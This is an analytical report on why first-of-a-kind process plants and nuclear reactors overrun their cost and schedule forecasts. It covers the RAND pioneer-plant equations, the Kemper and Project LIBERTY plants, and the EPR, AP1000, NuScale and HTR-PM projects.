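The 1981 equations do not predict delays, but the data include some information about them. Start-up took an average of seven months, twice the three and a half months that owners had planned. The great majority of plants finished within four months, so a few very long start-ups, including one of 34 months, account for much of the difference. At several of the plants with the longest schedule overruns, the owners had rushed the early stages.

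RAND studied delays separately in *Understanding process plant schedule slippage and startup costs* (Myers, Shangraw and Devey, 1986). Start-up delays are especially expensive because the operators are already on the payroll and raw materials may have arrived. Schedule and cost overruns can also differ greatly in size. Independent Project Analysis' *Gas Plant Cost, Schedule Targeting Trails Industry Average* found that a later group of gas plants overran their schedules by an average of nearly 30%, but their budgets by only about 11%.

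### How far to trust the equations

The companies volunteered their data and made the final choice of plants. The RAND team asked them to pick plants with reliable records, and not to pick any plant solely because its cost or output had differed from expectations. The team received data on 58 plants but dropped 14 because key information was missing. All the plants in the analysis had reached operation, so the sample leaves out projects abandoned during construction, just as the large databases do. Confidentiality agreements ruled out even graphs of individual plants, which makes it hard for anyone else to check the results.

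The ratings for impurities and waste depended on engineers' judgement, and the companies supplied them years after most of the plants had opened. An engineer who knows that a plant went badly may remember its development as more troubled than it seemed at the time, which would make the equations look better at prediction than they are. Merrow and colleagues reported that engineers rating projects still in development rarely disagreed by more than one point. The scales are therefore fairly consistent, but engineers who already know the outcome could agree with one another and still be biased. Hindsight is less likely to distort a count of new steps.

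The measures of fit are probably too high, because the team tried many variables and kept those that worked best on the same plants. In the output analysis, the standard correction for using four variables lowers the R-squared only from 0.90 to 0.89, but it doesn't account for the twenty or so other variables the team considered. In the cost analysis, several estimates often come from a single plant and share its final cost, impurity rating and number of steps, so the 106 estimates provide less independent evidence than estimates from 106 separate plants would.

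The RAND team also excluded 18 cost estimates, mostly because their data were incomplete or inconsistent. It found some of these problems by re-examining estimates that the early equations had predicted badly. The team insisted it never removed an estimate just for being unusual. Even so, looking for data faults mainly among the badly predicted estimates tends to improve the equations' fit. Statistical checks showed no sign that one or two plants had produced the results, but only a new sample could show how well the equations predict.

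Some of the excluded figures were estimates that managers had rejected as too high and sent back for reduction. Estimators usually complied by cutting the contingency and making more optimistic assumptions, and the new figures routinely fell even further below the final cost. Leaving them out makes sense in a study of estimating as a technical problem, but it also means the equation understates the effect of pressure from managers.

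The effect of poor management is also unclear. The team couldn't estimate its cost, and none of the management characteristics it recorded was related strongly enough to the results to show an effect. Myers and Devey returned to the question in *How Management Practices Can Affect Project Outcomes* (1984), using the same database, but they had little management data and called their analysis exploratory.

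These weaknesses affect the exact coefficients more than the general pattern. It is unsurprising that new technology and vague plans lead to low estimates, and output differs greatly between groups of plants. The claim that an outsider can predict a new plant's cost ratio to within about 0.08, the equation's standard error, has much weaker support.

### Later use by cost engineers

RAND soon tried to make the equations practical. Horvath's *Pioneer Plants Study User's Manual* (1983) explained how to collect the inputs for a new plant and calculate its likely cost error and output. In *An Analysis of the Cost, Schedule, and Performance of the Baseline SRC-I* (1983), Hess, Hayashi and colleagues applied the method to a proposed coal-processing plant and included the developer's comments in an appendix. Predictions made before construction avoid hindsight, but they test the equations only if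 the plant is built and its results are published.

The cost equation is still in use. AACE International offers it as a working spreadsheet, according to Hollmann's *Improve Your Contingency Estimates for More Realistic Project Budgets*. AACE International (2022) also used it to produce tables of contingency and accuracy ranges for early or small projects, where a fuller risk analysis may not be practical. AACE recommends that users adjust the figures to fit their own experience, much as the RAND team urged companies to estimate similar equations from their own past projects.

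Hollmann contrasts this approach with line-item ranging, which became popular in the 1980s. An estimator gives each item in the budget a low and a high value, and a computer draws random values from these ranges thousands of times to find the spread of total costs. The method produced an average contingency of about 9%, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, whatever the project's risks. An estimator who assigns a range to the price of piping is unlikely to allow for the chance that the whole process needs another unit. The RAND equation starts with features of the whole project, such as its share of new technology, and uses data from past plants to estimate their combined effect on cost.

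Merrow later founded Independent Project Analysis, a consultancy that uses a similar method on a much larger scale. By 2015 its databases held more than 5,000 major projects, with over 1,500 variables for each, according to Independent Project Analysis (2015). It interviews project teams in person, removes the effects of external factors and builds statistical models of cost, schedule and operability. In Hollmann's view, decades of such research have proven the effects of project definition, new technology and complexity. This supports the direction of RAND's results, though not necessarily its 1981 coefficients.

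Widespread use also makes the original equation harder to test. Merrow and colleagues noted that some companies had already begun to adjust their estimates to reflect the research. If an estimator uses the equation to add contingency and the final cost matches the new estimate, the equation has worked. But an outsider who doesn't know about the adjustment would apply the equation again and conclude that it exaggerates the error.

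### Predictable in aggregate but not in detail

The equations use a few coarse facts about each plant. An owner can use them to predict that a plant with four new steps and little data from earlier plants will probably produce far less than planned, but not to identify which pipe will corrode. Estimators face a similar problem. They usually add money for the uncertainties they have noticed, but much of the overrun comes from problems that nobody has identified.

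An owner can still use such a warning, most simply by raising the estimate or cancelling the project. Many chemical and oil companies already required a projected after-tax return of 25–40% a year on projects using unproven technology, which allowed for bad surprises in general. This requirement could compensate for the average error, but it treated a plant with one new step much like a plant with five.

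The RAND team found no improvement in companies' estimates over about 12 years, even though the companies had reason to expect trouble with new plants. This was partly because most companies mainly built standard plants, for which ordinary methods worked reasonably well. Many also kept poor records or never analysed them, a problem that RAND's *Industry Information Practices and the Failure to Remember* later examined. After a failure, companies often found the immediate cause, fixed it and felt confident that it would not recur. They were often right about that fault, but the next new plant would have a different one.

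Forecasters ignored a consistent pattern partly because they reasoned poorly and partly because they lacked the data. The evidence was in the confidential files of 34 companies, and no single company could have calculated RAND's equations from its own plants. A better forecaster inside one company could have made larger allowances for new technology, but would have had to guess how large.

It is harder to tell whether anyone could have predicted the individual faults. The impurity ratings suggest that engineers had often seen signs of trouble during development, though hindsight may have distorted their memories. Someone with a better grasp of chemistry might have made more use of those signs. The advantage of measured balances over calculated ones suggests that engineers could work out only so much from the theory of the time. The data do not show how much of the rest better theory would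 have revealed and how much could be learned only from an operating plant.

Owners can avoid some faults without predicting them. Companies in the sample often introduced several new steps in one plant when they could have tried each separately. Every plant that produced less than 40% of its capacity had at least four new steps, and engineers had no data from earlier plants for most of its balances. Trying one step at a time reduces the risk to each plant but takes longer, and in some processes the new steps depend on one another and have to start together. Merrow and colleagues also advised companies to run the first plant before designing the next. A company that doesn't wait may repeat the first plant's faults in the second.

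## Process plants built since the RAND study

Plants that processed solids did worst in RAND's 1981 sample, but RAND could not establish why from the data. In *A Quantitative Assessment of R&D Requirements for Solids Processing Technology*, Merrow (1986) examined ore processors, resin plants, synthetic fuel plants and similar facilities, and attributed their poor performance more to physical and mechanical difficulties than to chemistry. Operators had trouble moving material through the plant, corrosion and abrasion damaged equipment, and waste was especially hard to handle. Newer solids plants performed no better than older ones.

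Poor performance was again associated with incomplete knowledge of heat and material balances, which fits a mechanical explanation. An engineer can calculate the pump size a liquid needs from its density and viscosity, but damp coal or chopped straw can pack down, stick to the walls or form a bridge over an outlet, depending on its moisture and particle size.

Solids are hard to test on a small scale. A chemist can test a reaction in a flask, but a blockage may appear only in a full-size machine, or only with the wettest batch of raw material. Two later American plants, one processing brown coal and the other corn stalks, had both problems.

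### The Kemper County gasification plant

Mississippi Power, a subsidiary of the utility Southern Company, broke ground on a plant in Kemper County, Mississippi, in June 2010. The company planned to turn lignite, a soft brown coal that is nearly half water at this site, into gas for turbines. It also planned to capture about 65% of the carbon dioxide and send it to old oilfields to bring up more oil.

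The coal had to pass through a long chain of steps. Machines dried and milled it, then fed it under pressure into two gasifiers, where it reacted with air. Coolers used heat from the gas to make steam, filters caught the ash, and scrubbers washed out ammonia. Solvent units then removed carbon dioxide and sulphur before the gas reached the turbines.

By June 2017, the total cost, including the mine and the carbon dioxide pipeline, had passed $7.5 billion, according to Power Magazine. State regulators had capped the cost at $2.88 billion, but the cap evidently excluded part of that total, so comparing the two figures would exaggerate the overrun. The work that the cap did cover went $3 billion over it, costing about twice as much as the regulators had allowed.

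Mississippi Power had planned to open the plant in May 2014. The turbines started that year on natural gas, but operators did not feed coal to a gasifier until July 2016. Southern stopped gasification on 28 June 2017.

Southern, the engineering company KBR and the US Department of Energy had developed the gasifier at a test site in Wilsonville, Alabama. Howard Herzog of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Utility Dive that the commercial plant scaled up the pilot by a factor of more than 100. The dryers and solvent units were the largest of their kind, and the dust filters were three times the size of any before them, according to the National Energy Technology Laboratory's *Kemper County Energy Facility* (2017). A plant diagram in Lunsford's *Kemper County IGCC* (2017) indicates that some of the commercial equipment had never run at Wilsonville.

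Despite the jump in size, the gasifier took coal at the full design rate and was available more than 90% of the time once coal feed began. But the whole plant's availability for producing gas peaked at 38%, which the National Energy Technology Laboratory considers typical of a gasification plant's first year.

Lunsford puts the electricity generated from coal gas at 164,900 megawatt-hours. The plant would have generated that in about two weeks at full capacity, so it produced about 4% of its potential in roughly a year of coal operation. That is far below the 50% that RAND regarded as poor, though RAND's measure left out the first six months.

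Five problems remained when gasification stopped:

| Part of the plant | Fault at full scale | State in mid-2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Coal dryers | Lignite often outside the design range for moisture and particle size | After changes in May and June, two dryers could do the work of three |
| Gasifier lining | Badly installed lining flaked off and blocked the removal of ash | Replacement due in October |
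| Gas coolers | Steam tubes leaked at their supports | Worst tubes plugged; too little running time to prove the repair |
| Gas scrubbers | Excess water overwhelmed the next unit when both gasifiers ran at high rates | New trays due in October |
| Ammonia recovery | Salts formed and limited capacity | Changes to acid and caustic dosing in progress |

Most of these faults were physical or mechanical, which is consistent with Merrow's study, though the salts were a chemical problem. Better reasoning or management might have prevented some of them. The lining began to flake while it was drying, before the gasifier ran on coal, but the construction schedule left no time to replace it. Stress calculations later showed that the cooler tubes were too thin at their supports. Engineers could have run similar calculations on the drawings, provided they knew the real loads. The scrubber problem was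 harder to foresee because it occurred only when two full-size gasifiers ran together.

The gas fouled the cooler tubes less than designers had expected, so operators could plug a whole set of leaking tubes and still cool the gas at full coal feed. But Magnolia Tribune's *A High-Profile ‘Clean Coal’ Project Staggers* reports that Southern told investors it needed to redesign and replace a key piece of equipment, partly because of coal ash. The work would have cost $164 million and taken up to two years.

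Southern gave the price of natural gas as its main reason for stopping. By 2017 the long-term price forecast was more than 70% lower than when regulators approved the project in 2010, and the turbines could burn natural gas without the coal equipment. The IEA, an intergovernmental energy agency, instead points to the rapid scale-up of the gasification technology and says carbon capture was not the issue. Whistleblowers accused Mississippi Power of concealing cost overruns and pushing unrealistic timetables, which the company denies.

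The work under the cap cost twice the permitted amount, and coal reached the gasifier more than two years late. Cheap gas cannot explain either problem, though it can explain why Southern didn't pay for the remaining repairs.

### Project LIBERTY and the corn stalks

In 2014 the American ethanol producer POET and the Dutch company DSM opened Project LIBERTY in Emmetsburg, Iowa. It cost $275 million, according to Biofuels Digest's *Arbitrators award POET $7.5 million in dispute against Andritz over pre-treatment design* (2019). The plant was meant to process 700 tonnes of corn stover (the stalks, leaves, husks and cobs left after harvest) a day and make 20 million gallons of ethanol a year, rising to 25 million.

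Stover arrives in bales. Workers and machines remove the string or net wrap, shred the bales and move the pieces to pretreatment, where acid opens up the fibres. Enzymes can then turn the cellulose into sugar, which yeast ferments into ethanol.

POET had operated a pilot plant in South Dakota since 2008. *POET-DSM Project LIBERTY* (Dishman, 2019) states that all the technologies in the commercial plant had run either there or at suppliers' sites. *POET Outlines Lessons from 4-Year Long Startup of Project Liberty* (Advanced Biofuels USA, 2019) gives lessons from POET staff, who reported that enzymes and fermentation were not a major source of problems during the commercial plant's four-year start-up. They had more trouble with removing net wrap and with pretreatment, where the main lesson was that stover does not behave like wood chips.

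In 2010, POET hired the equipment maker Andritz to design the pretreatment system. Biofuels Digest's *Poet sues Andritz over failed 2G feedstock pretreatment system* (2017) reported that POET later sued, claiming that the $25 million system had never produced usable material despite a year and a half of redesigns. Andritz replied that POET had missed deadlines. Because the system could not prepare stover economically at scale, arbitrators unanimously awarded POET $7.5 million, far less than the $33 million at stake.

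POET-DSM overhauled the pretreatment equipment in 2017 and announced that it was running 80% of the time. Dishman reports a 434% improvement in pretreatment uptime over two years. Since uptime cannot exceed 100%, the equipment must have been running less than a quarter of the time before. But by March 2019, nearly five years after operations began, the company had not set a date for the guaranteed performance test. It was still aiming for the industry to produce 3.5 billion gallons of cellulosic ethanol a year by 2022, the planned output of at least 140 such plants.

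In November 2019 POET-DSM paused commercial production and switched the plant to research on operating efficiency. The company blamed the US Environmental Protection Agency in its press release, according to Biorefineria's *POET-DSM will pause commercial production of cellulosic ethanol* (2019). Policy may well have determined the timing, but as at Kemper, the owner cited an outside cause for closing a plant that had not shown it could run steadily at its design rate.

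### Why the bales were so difficult

Quang Nguyen, an engineer with decades of experience in pulp, paper and ethanol plants, reviewed the cellulosic biofuel industry's failures for Idaho National Laboratory. *Engineering Assessment of Publicly Proposed Cellulosic Biofuel Plant Design* (Nguyen, 2020) concludes that most pioneer cellulosic plants worldwide never reached design capacity, and that variable raw material was a major reason.

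Moisture greatly reduced the equipment's capacity. A screw conveyor that moved 11.2 tons of stover an hour at 6% moisture moved only 2.2 tons at 30%, and its motor surged. A hammer mill's capacity fell from 15 tons an hour at 7% moisture to less than 8 at 20%. LIBERTY's design rate works out to about 32 American tons an hour, so a plant of that size would need three such conveyors for stover at 6% moisture and 15 for stover at 30%.

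Machines remove the string or wrap from at most about 95% of bales. A plant the size of LIBERTY would use well over 1,000 bales a day, so workers would have to clear at least 60 by hand. Any string they miss can block pipes and machinery. Soil in the bales wears out the screws that feed the pretreatment reactor, and fine particles clog the screws' drainage holes.

The plants typically stored less than 12 hours' supply of prepared stover, so a jam in the shredding area could soon stop the pretreatment reactor, and problems in the reactor could back up into the shredding area.

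Nguyen found that several companies had relied on suppliers' guarantees without adequate tests, or had tested equipment only on stover that met the specification. Some machines came from the wood industry, and many of the operators came from corn-grain ethanol plants, where they had learned little about handling bales. Plants with fixed-price contracts had more operating problems than those whose owners reimbursed the builder's costs, possibly because the owner's and contractor's engineers worked together less closely. That comparison covers only six plants, three of them pilots, and a difference in technology could also explain the result.

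Nguyen recommends preparing stover at separate depots. His laboratory has studied this approach for years, which may incline him to see raw material as the central problem. But POET's own account of its start-up and the cost of its pretreatment dispute also support that view.

### What successful tests had measured

Some of the equipment for liquids and gases gave little trouble, although Kemper's gas coolers, scrubbers and ammonia recovery unit all had faults. Kemper's solvent units were the first to treat gas from an air-blown gasifier, but the National Energy Technology Laboratory reports that they ran without difficulty. Their builders could draw on an established commercial solvent process. LIBERTY's fermentation process had been tested for years at pilot scale, and its distillation equipment was standard in the ethanol industry. These units and Kemper's gasifier show that a large increase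 in scale does not always cause failure, which agrees with RAND's finding that plant size had no detectable effect on output.

A long pilot programme can still miss the main risk. The Spanish company Abengoa built a cellulosic ethanol plant in Hugoton, Kansas, after testing its enzyme process for more than 30,000 hours at pilot scale and 6,000 hours at demonstration scale, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Abengoa*. Abengoa Bioenergy (2015) reported that its pilot plants had met their target for gallons of ethanol per ton of biomass. But yield per ton mainly tests the conversion process, and a pilot plant can meet the target with a slow, steady supply of good stover. A commercial plant also has to move hundreds of tons a day into the process.

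The Hugoton plant's fate is weak evidence about the technology, because the plant's parent company went bankrupt. Advanced Biofuels USA's *Is Cellulosic Ethanol Dead?* reports that a buyer paid $48.5 million for the plant in late 2016. But Nguyen reports that all three pioneer plants in the United States had severe difficulties with bales.

Companies could have discovered many of these difficulties without building a complete plant. They could have run full-size conveyors and mills on stover of varying moisture, which is how Nguyen advises choosing equipment. Information about how weather affects drying was also available. In one Wisconsin harvest study, stover dried enough to bale within four days in only one of four trials.

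Other information takes longer to collect. Farmers in the main corn states harvest stover once a year, usually between mid-September and the end of November, and the bales then absorb rain and decay outdoors for months. Engineers cannot imitate an old bale by wetting a fresh one, because a decayed bale behaves differently in the machinery even at the same moisture content. They may have to wait for a wet autumn, and then through the winter, to learn how their equipment handles bales stored outside in those conditions.

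## Case histories of new water-cooled and gas-cooled reactors

Most of the problems at Kemper and LIBERTY involved solids. Pressurised-water reactors mainly handle water and steam, and more than 200 of them were running when construction began on two new versions, the European Pressurised Reactor (EPR) and the American AP1000. The first units of both designs still began operating years late and far over budget.

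In a pressurised-water reactor, pumps drive hot water at high pressure through a core of uranium fuel. The water passes its heat to a second circuit, where steam forms and turns a turbine. French and German companies developed one such design, the EPR, in the 1990s. It has four separate sets of emergency equipment and a double-walled containment building, and generates about 1,600 megawatts. The AP1000, another pressurised-water reactor, from the American company Westinghouse, generates about 1,100 megawatts. It relies on gravity and natural circulation for emergency cooling, so it needs fewer pumps and pipes, and Westinghouse planned to assemble much of it from prefabricated modules.

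### Planned and actual results

| Project | Planned cost | Latest cost | Price basis | Planned opening | Actual or expected opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olkiluoto 3, Finland (EPR) | €3bn | €12bn | Not stated | 2009 | April 2023 |
| Flamanville 3, France (EPR) | €3.3bn | €13.2bn | 2005 and 2015 prices, without financing | 2012 | December 2024 |
| Taishan 1 and 2, China (EPR) | €8bn | €12.3bn | Not stated | 2013–14 | December 2018, September 2019 |
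| Hinkley Point C, England (EPR) | £18bn | £35bn | 2016 and 2015 prices | End of 2025 | 2030 |
| Sanmen 1 and 2, China (AP1000) | No comparable figure | No comparable figure | – | 2013–14 | September and November 2018 |
| Vogtle 3 and 4, US (AP1000) | $14bn | About $35bn | Current prices, with financing | 2016–17 | July 2023, April 2024 |
| V.C. Summer 2 and 3, US (AP1000) | $9.8bn | About $9bn spent | Current prices | 2016–19 | Abandoned in July 2017 |

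The costs for Olkiluoto and Taishan come from Greenpeace France's *Coût du « nouveau nucléaire »* (2024). Greenpeace opposes nuclear power, but the paper cites EDF and the French state auditor. The Finnish owner, TVO, paid less than half of the Olkiluoto total because it had signed a fixed-price contract. Most of the overrun fell on the French builder, Areva.

Flamanville has several official cost figures. The auditor's latest is €23.7 billion in 2023 prices, including interest during construction, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *France's nuclear ambitions face hurdles*. That is seven times the original estimate of €3.3 billion, but the original estimate excluded interest and used 2005 prices. In 2015 prices, the original estimate is about €3.8 billion and the overrun without financing is roughly 250%.

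V.C. Summer's owners spent slightly less than their original budget and got no electricity, a loss that the large overrun databases leave out.

### Building before the drawings were complete

A reactor building has thousands of openings for pipes and cables. Workers have to place the openings and the steel reinforcement before pouring the concrete, so designers need to know by then where each pipe will run. If a pipe's route changes afterwards, workers may have to cut through a finished wall, and the regulator may have to approve the change. Engineers also have to redo the safety calculations, and other jobs in the same room have to wait.

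Areva and its German partner Siemens began pouring concrete at Olkiluoto in 2005 with much of the detailed design unfinished. The Finnish regulator, STUK, investigated in 2006 after problems with the concrete of the base slab and the welding of the containment's steel liner. It found that the builders had underestimated how long detailed design would take. The builders then spent years revising the digital control system because regulators wanted the safety functions to be more independent of the ordinary controls.

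EDF made the same mistake at Flamanville. It began construction in December 2007 and planned to open the reactor in 2012, according to OPECST's *Note à l’attention des membres de l’Office* (2019), a briefing for the French parliament's science and technology office. EDF later asked Jean-Martin Folz, a former head of the carmaker PSA, to investigate. In *La construction de l’EPR de Flamanville* (2019), Folz blamed an unrealistic first estimate and engineering studies that were not advanced enough at the start, among other causes. He also found a loss of competence at EDF and no "culture of quality", according to AFP's report on SpaceWar.

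The companies could have known on the day construction began that the drawings were unfinished, and the RAND study had shown in 1981 that poor project definition leads to low estimates. But they had reasons to start quickly. Greenpeace France's *EPR un fiasco international* (2022) recalls that the EPR's promoters expected to export dozens of units. They needed a working example to show customers.

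Many in the industry put more weight on lost skills. Jean Fluchère, a former director of an EDF nuclear plant, agrees with Folz's report. His *Les cinq maux de l'EPR* (2019) lists the disorganisation of EDF's engineering after 20 years without construction, the decline of Areva and new rules from the safety regulator. The French government also told the Assemblée nationale that the industry had to relearn how to make components and manage a site of this size.

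China offers a partial test of whether lost skills explain the delays, because it was building many other reactors at the time. Taishan 1 took about nine years from first concrete to commercial operation, while Flamanville took 17 years to reach the grid and Olkiluoto nearly 18 years to enter regular service. An active industry seems to have helped a great deal, although Taishan's builders could also draw on work already done for the two European plants. But lost skills cannot explain why Taishan still opened about five years late. The difference was much smaller for the AP1000, with Sanmen 1 taking a little over nine years and Vogtle 3 a little over ten.

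The industry's other main explanation is changing regulation. In 2009 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required new reactors to withstand the impact of a large aircraft, and Westinghouse had to redesign the AP1000's outer shield building. Georgia's regulators had approved the Vogtle project a few months before the final rule. But the NRC had published a draft in 2007, so planners knew a requirement was coming, though not how much it would cost.

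At Hinkley Point, EDF says British rules led to some 7,000 design changes, which required 35% more steel and 25% more concrete than the original design. British regulators had accepted the general design in 2012, four years before EDF made its final decision to build. EDF could therefore have known the main requirements when it set the £18 billion budget, even if it had not yet worked out all their consequences. EDF's first forecast dates from 2007, when its British chief executive promised nuclear power before Christmas 2017, according to *Hinkley Point C Is Late* (Watts, 2026).

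Critics doubt that the next projects will avoid the same trouble. The British government plans to copy Hinkley's design at Sizewell C, at a cost of £40.5–47.7 billion, with full operation in 2039. According to the Public Accounts Committee's *Sizewell C* (2026), other projects with this design have run up to 14 years late. Dalton's *France 'Far From Ready' To Build Six New Nuclear Power Plants* (2025) reports that the French state auditor wants EDF to delay the decision to build the EPR2, a simplified successor, until detailed studies are complete.

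### The AP1000's modules

Westinghouse expected modules to shorten construction. A factory would weld steel walls and floors into sections small enough to transport, site workers would join them into structures of up to about 1,000 tonnes, and a crane would lift each structure into place. Factory work can continue while other crews prepare the ground, so the plan saves time if the sections arrive on schedule and fit.

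A new factory in Lake Charles, Louisiana, supplied the first module sections for Vogtle and V.C. Summer. The factory had little experience of nuclear work, and sections often arrived late, with faulty welds or missing paperwork. A nuclear builder cannot install a part until its paperwork is in order, because the owner has to prove that every safety-related weld meets the specification. Crews at the sites had to finish and repair sections that the factory should have delivered complete, and they could not place concrete or install equipment until the surrounding structures were ready.

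The failure of modular construction at the two American projects was mostly institutional. NRC inspectors were reporting quality problems at the Lake Charles module factory in 2011, about two years before either project poured its first nuclear concrete. The owners could have delayed construction until the factory had produced a series of acceptable modules. The general method was familiar, since shipyards had used large modules for decades.

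The owners of V.C. Summer received an even clearer warning from Bechtel, an engineering company they had hired to review the project. In early 2016 Bechtel reported that the design was still incomplete and the official completion dates were unrealistic. The owners did not give the report to state regulators. Westinghouse went bankrupt in March 2017, and the owners abandoned the reactors four months later. Two former executives of SCANA, the parent of the lead owner, later pleaded guilty to fraud over their statements about the project's progress. A better forecast would have changed little, because the owners already had one and concealed it.

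Vogtle's owners took over management of the site and finished the project. Breakthrough Journal's *From Paper to Real-Life Reactors*, from a think tank that supports nuclear power, describes how crews repeatedly met problems that would have been minor in a prototype, stopped work, lost many hours of labour and sometimes had to ask the regulator for approval before continuing.

### Welds and forgings at Flamanville

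Four large pipes carry steam from Flamanville's reactor to the turbine. Each passes through the two walls of the containment building and has two welds in the gap between the walls, as shown by ASN, France's nuclear safety regulator at the time, in *Deviations affecting the welds on the main steam lines* (2019).

For these pipes, EDF and Areva's reactor business, now called Framatome, had chosen break preclusion, in which designers treat a complete break as so unlikely that the plant need not be protected against all its consequences. In return, the pipes must be designed, made and inspected to stricter requirements. But Framatome did not pass all these requirements on to the subcontractor that made the welds. The welders worked to a lower standard, and some of the metal was less tough than the safety case assumed.

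EDF declared the problem to ASN on 30 November 2017, according to EDF's *The Group, its strategy and activities*. By then the eight welds were hard to reach. EDF hoped to leave them in place until after the reactor had opened, but in 2019 ASN told it to repair them first. World Nuclear News' *Minister calls for EDF to revive French nuclear industry* reports that the repairs raised the construction cost by €1.5 billion to €12.4 billion and delayed fuel loading until the end of 2022. Repairs eventually involved about a hundred welds across the secondary circuits, and EDF had to qualify welding robots for those between the walls, according to EDF's *Universal Registration Document 2020*.

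Before the first weld, the companies had all the information needed to avoid this expense. They had written the requirement themselves and could have conveyed it with a line in the subcontract.

The reactor vessel's lid, which weighs about 100 tonnes, had a different defect. When a large steel ingot cools, carbon collects in the last metal to solidify, and the forge has to cut enough of that metal away. Creusot Forge, which began making Flamanville's lid in 2006, cut away too little. Steel with excess carbon is less tough, so a crack could spread more easily if the temperature changed suddenly.

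Areva discovered the excess carbon in late 2014, when it cut up and tested a similar lid. Metallurgists had understood the separation of carbon in ingots for decades, and Areva could have tested a sacrificial part in 2006. Finding the fault required a physical test, but not an operating reactor. The episode also complicates the complaint about changing rules, because Areva found the fault while testing to meet a new one. French regulations adopted at the end of 2005 required manufacturers to demonstrate that large components had uniform properties.

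The regulator allowed EDF to start the reactor on condition that it replace the lid at the first full inspection, according to Révolution Énergétique's *L’EPR de Flamanville entre officiellement en phase d’exploitation*. EDF scheduled that inspection to begin on 26 September 2026 and last 350 days. It involves 20,000 tasks and will cost several hundred million euros, according to AFP's report on Boursorama, *Nucléaire : l'EPR de Flamanville à l'arrêt samedi pour sa première inspection approfondie*.

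Flamanville also had a slow first year. It joined the grid in December 2024 but did not reach full power until 14 December 2025. By late September 2026 it had generated 9.9 terawatt-hours, more than 7 of them since January, so it generated less than 2.9 before 2026. Even if all of that came in the second half of 2025, output in months 7 to 12 was at most about 41% of capacity, below the 50% that RAND regarded as poor. Output then averaged about 74% of capacity from January to early September 2026, despite interruptions. Salt spray from a storm damaged electrical equipment in January, and EDF stopped the reactor in July to check two of its four main coolant pumps, according to Boursorama's *Nucléaire français : l'EPR de Flamanville mis à l'arrêt pour "contrôles"* (2026).

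### The AP1000's coolant pumps

Coolant pumps in most pressurised-water reactors have a shaft that passes through a seal to a motor outside. If the seal fails, reactor water leaks out. Westinghouse avoided the seal in its AP1000 reactor by using canned pumps, in which the motor and pump sit inside one pressure-tight casing and the reactor's own water lubricates the bearings. Navies had used canned pumps for decades, but the AP1000 needed much larger ones.

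The pumps also have to keep turning for a while after a power cut, so that water continues to carry heat away from the core. In a conventional pump, a heavy flywheel outside the casing supplies the momentum. The AP1000's flywheels had to fit inside the casing, where they spin in water, create friction and add to the load on the bearings.

The manufacturer, Curtiss-Wright, found several problems when it ran full-size pumps in a test loop. It modified the bearings, and in early 2013 it had to take pumps back from China after a piece of an impeller blade broke off during a test. Further changes followed, and Sanmen did not receive its final pumps until late 2015, two years after the first reactor was due to open. A pump fault later shut Sanmen 2 for much of 2019, and in 2023 Vogtle 4 had to replace one of its four pumps, which delayed its opening until the following spring.

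The cause was largely physical. Engineers could calculate average loads on the bearings, but the combined effects of heat, friction and small manufacturing defects became clear only after a full-size pump had run for many hours. The pump could be tested without a reactor, on a loop of hot pressurised water, so Westinghouse and its customers could have finished the tests before anyone poured concrete at Sanmen in 2009. They would still have lost several years, but before workers, equipment and borrowed money were tied up on site.

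In October 2022, after the Olkiluoto reactor had reached full power, inspectors found cracks in the impellers of its feedwater pumps, which supply water to the steam generators. The discovery delayed the plant's opening by another few months.

### Fuel damage at Taishan

In late 2020, nearly two years after Taishan 1 began commercial operation, operators noticed rising levels of radioactive gas in the cooling water. The gas normally stays inside sealed metal fuel rods, so some of the rods had to be leaking. China's environment ministry estimated that about five of the more than 60,000 rods in the core had failed. The owner shut the reactor in July 2021 and restarted it in August 2022.

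Each rod passes through metal grids, with small springs to hold it still against the flow of water. French investigators found that some springs had broken. The loose rods could then vibrate and rub against the grids until they wore through. CRIIRAD, a French organisation that monitors radioactivity, said that a whistleblower had blamed the flow of water through the bottom of the EPR's vessel, which makes the fuel assemblies vibrate. If this is right, the fault is partly in the reactor's design and not only in the fuel.

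EDF said that similar wear had already occurred in other French reactors, so engineers knew of the mechanism before Taishan opened. They could also have measured the flow in a scale model. They probably could not have predicted which springs would break, because corrosion, radiation and vibration act on the metal together over months or years. EDF used what it had learned to strengthen some of the fuel assemblies in Flamanville's first core.

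The five failed rods were less than 0.01% of the core, yet the reactor lost a year of output. Folz had cited Taishan in 2019 as evidence that the EPR's design was sound, and Nuclear Engineering International reported then that Taishan's second unit had just entered commercial service. Taishan had shown by then that an EPR could run at full power, but it had not operated long enough to show how the fuel would age.

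### Smaller and gas-cooled designs

Some developers hope to avoid these problems with smaller reactors that factories can make in series. The American company NuScale designed a water-cooled module with the core and steam generator inside one vessel and no coolant pumps. Utah Associated Municipal Power Systems, a group of local utilities, planned to build the first plant at Idaho National Laboratory. In 2021 the partners expected a six-module, 462-megawatt plant to cost $5.3 billion. In January 2023 they raised the estimate to $9.3 billion, or about $20,000 per kilowatt. The expected price of electricity rose from $58 to $89 per megawatt-hour, even with federal subsidies.

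The partners cancelled the project that November because too few utilities had signed up for the power. They attributed most of the increase to higher prices for steel and other materials and to higher borrowing costs. The plant's design had also become more detailed since 2021. Because the estimate rose before construction began, the utilities could leave without paying for a half-built plant. In that respect, the planning process worked better than it had at V.C. Summer. NuScale has since won American approval for its 77-megawatt module but has no plant in operation.

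China has taken a small gas-cooled design further with the HTR-PM at Shidao Bay, which has two reactors, each with a planned heat output of 250 megawatts, and one 210-megawatt turbine. Helium carries heat from several hundred thousand graphite balls, each about the size of a tennis ball and filled with tiny coated grains of uranium. Tsinghua University had run a 10-megawatt version since 2000, so each new reactor was 25 times as powerful as its predecessor.

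Construction began in December 2012, and the builders expected to finish in about five years. The plant joined the grid in December 2021 and entered commercial operation in December 2023, roughly six years late. The delay came largely from supporting equipment. The steam generators and the helium blowers, which use magnetic bearings, were among the new components that took longest to develop and make. In 2023 operators cut the power to the cooling systems while each reactor was producing 200 megawatts of heat. Both reactors cooled down safely on their own, which showed that the central safety idea worked at full size.

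Linglong One, on the island of Hainan, is a 125-megawatt water-cooled reactor. Its owner, China National Nuclear Corporation, began construction in July 2021 and planned to finish 58 months later, in May 2026. In October 2025 the reactor passed its cold tests, in which operators pressurise the cooling circuits without fuel. At that point the company still aimed to open it in the first half of 2026.

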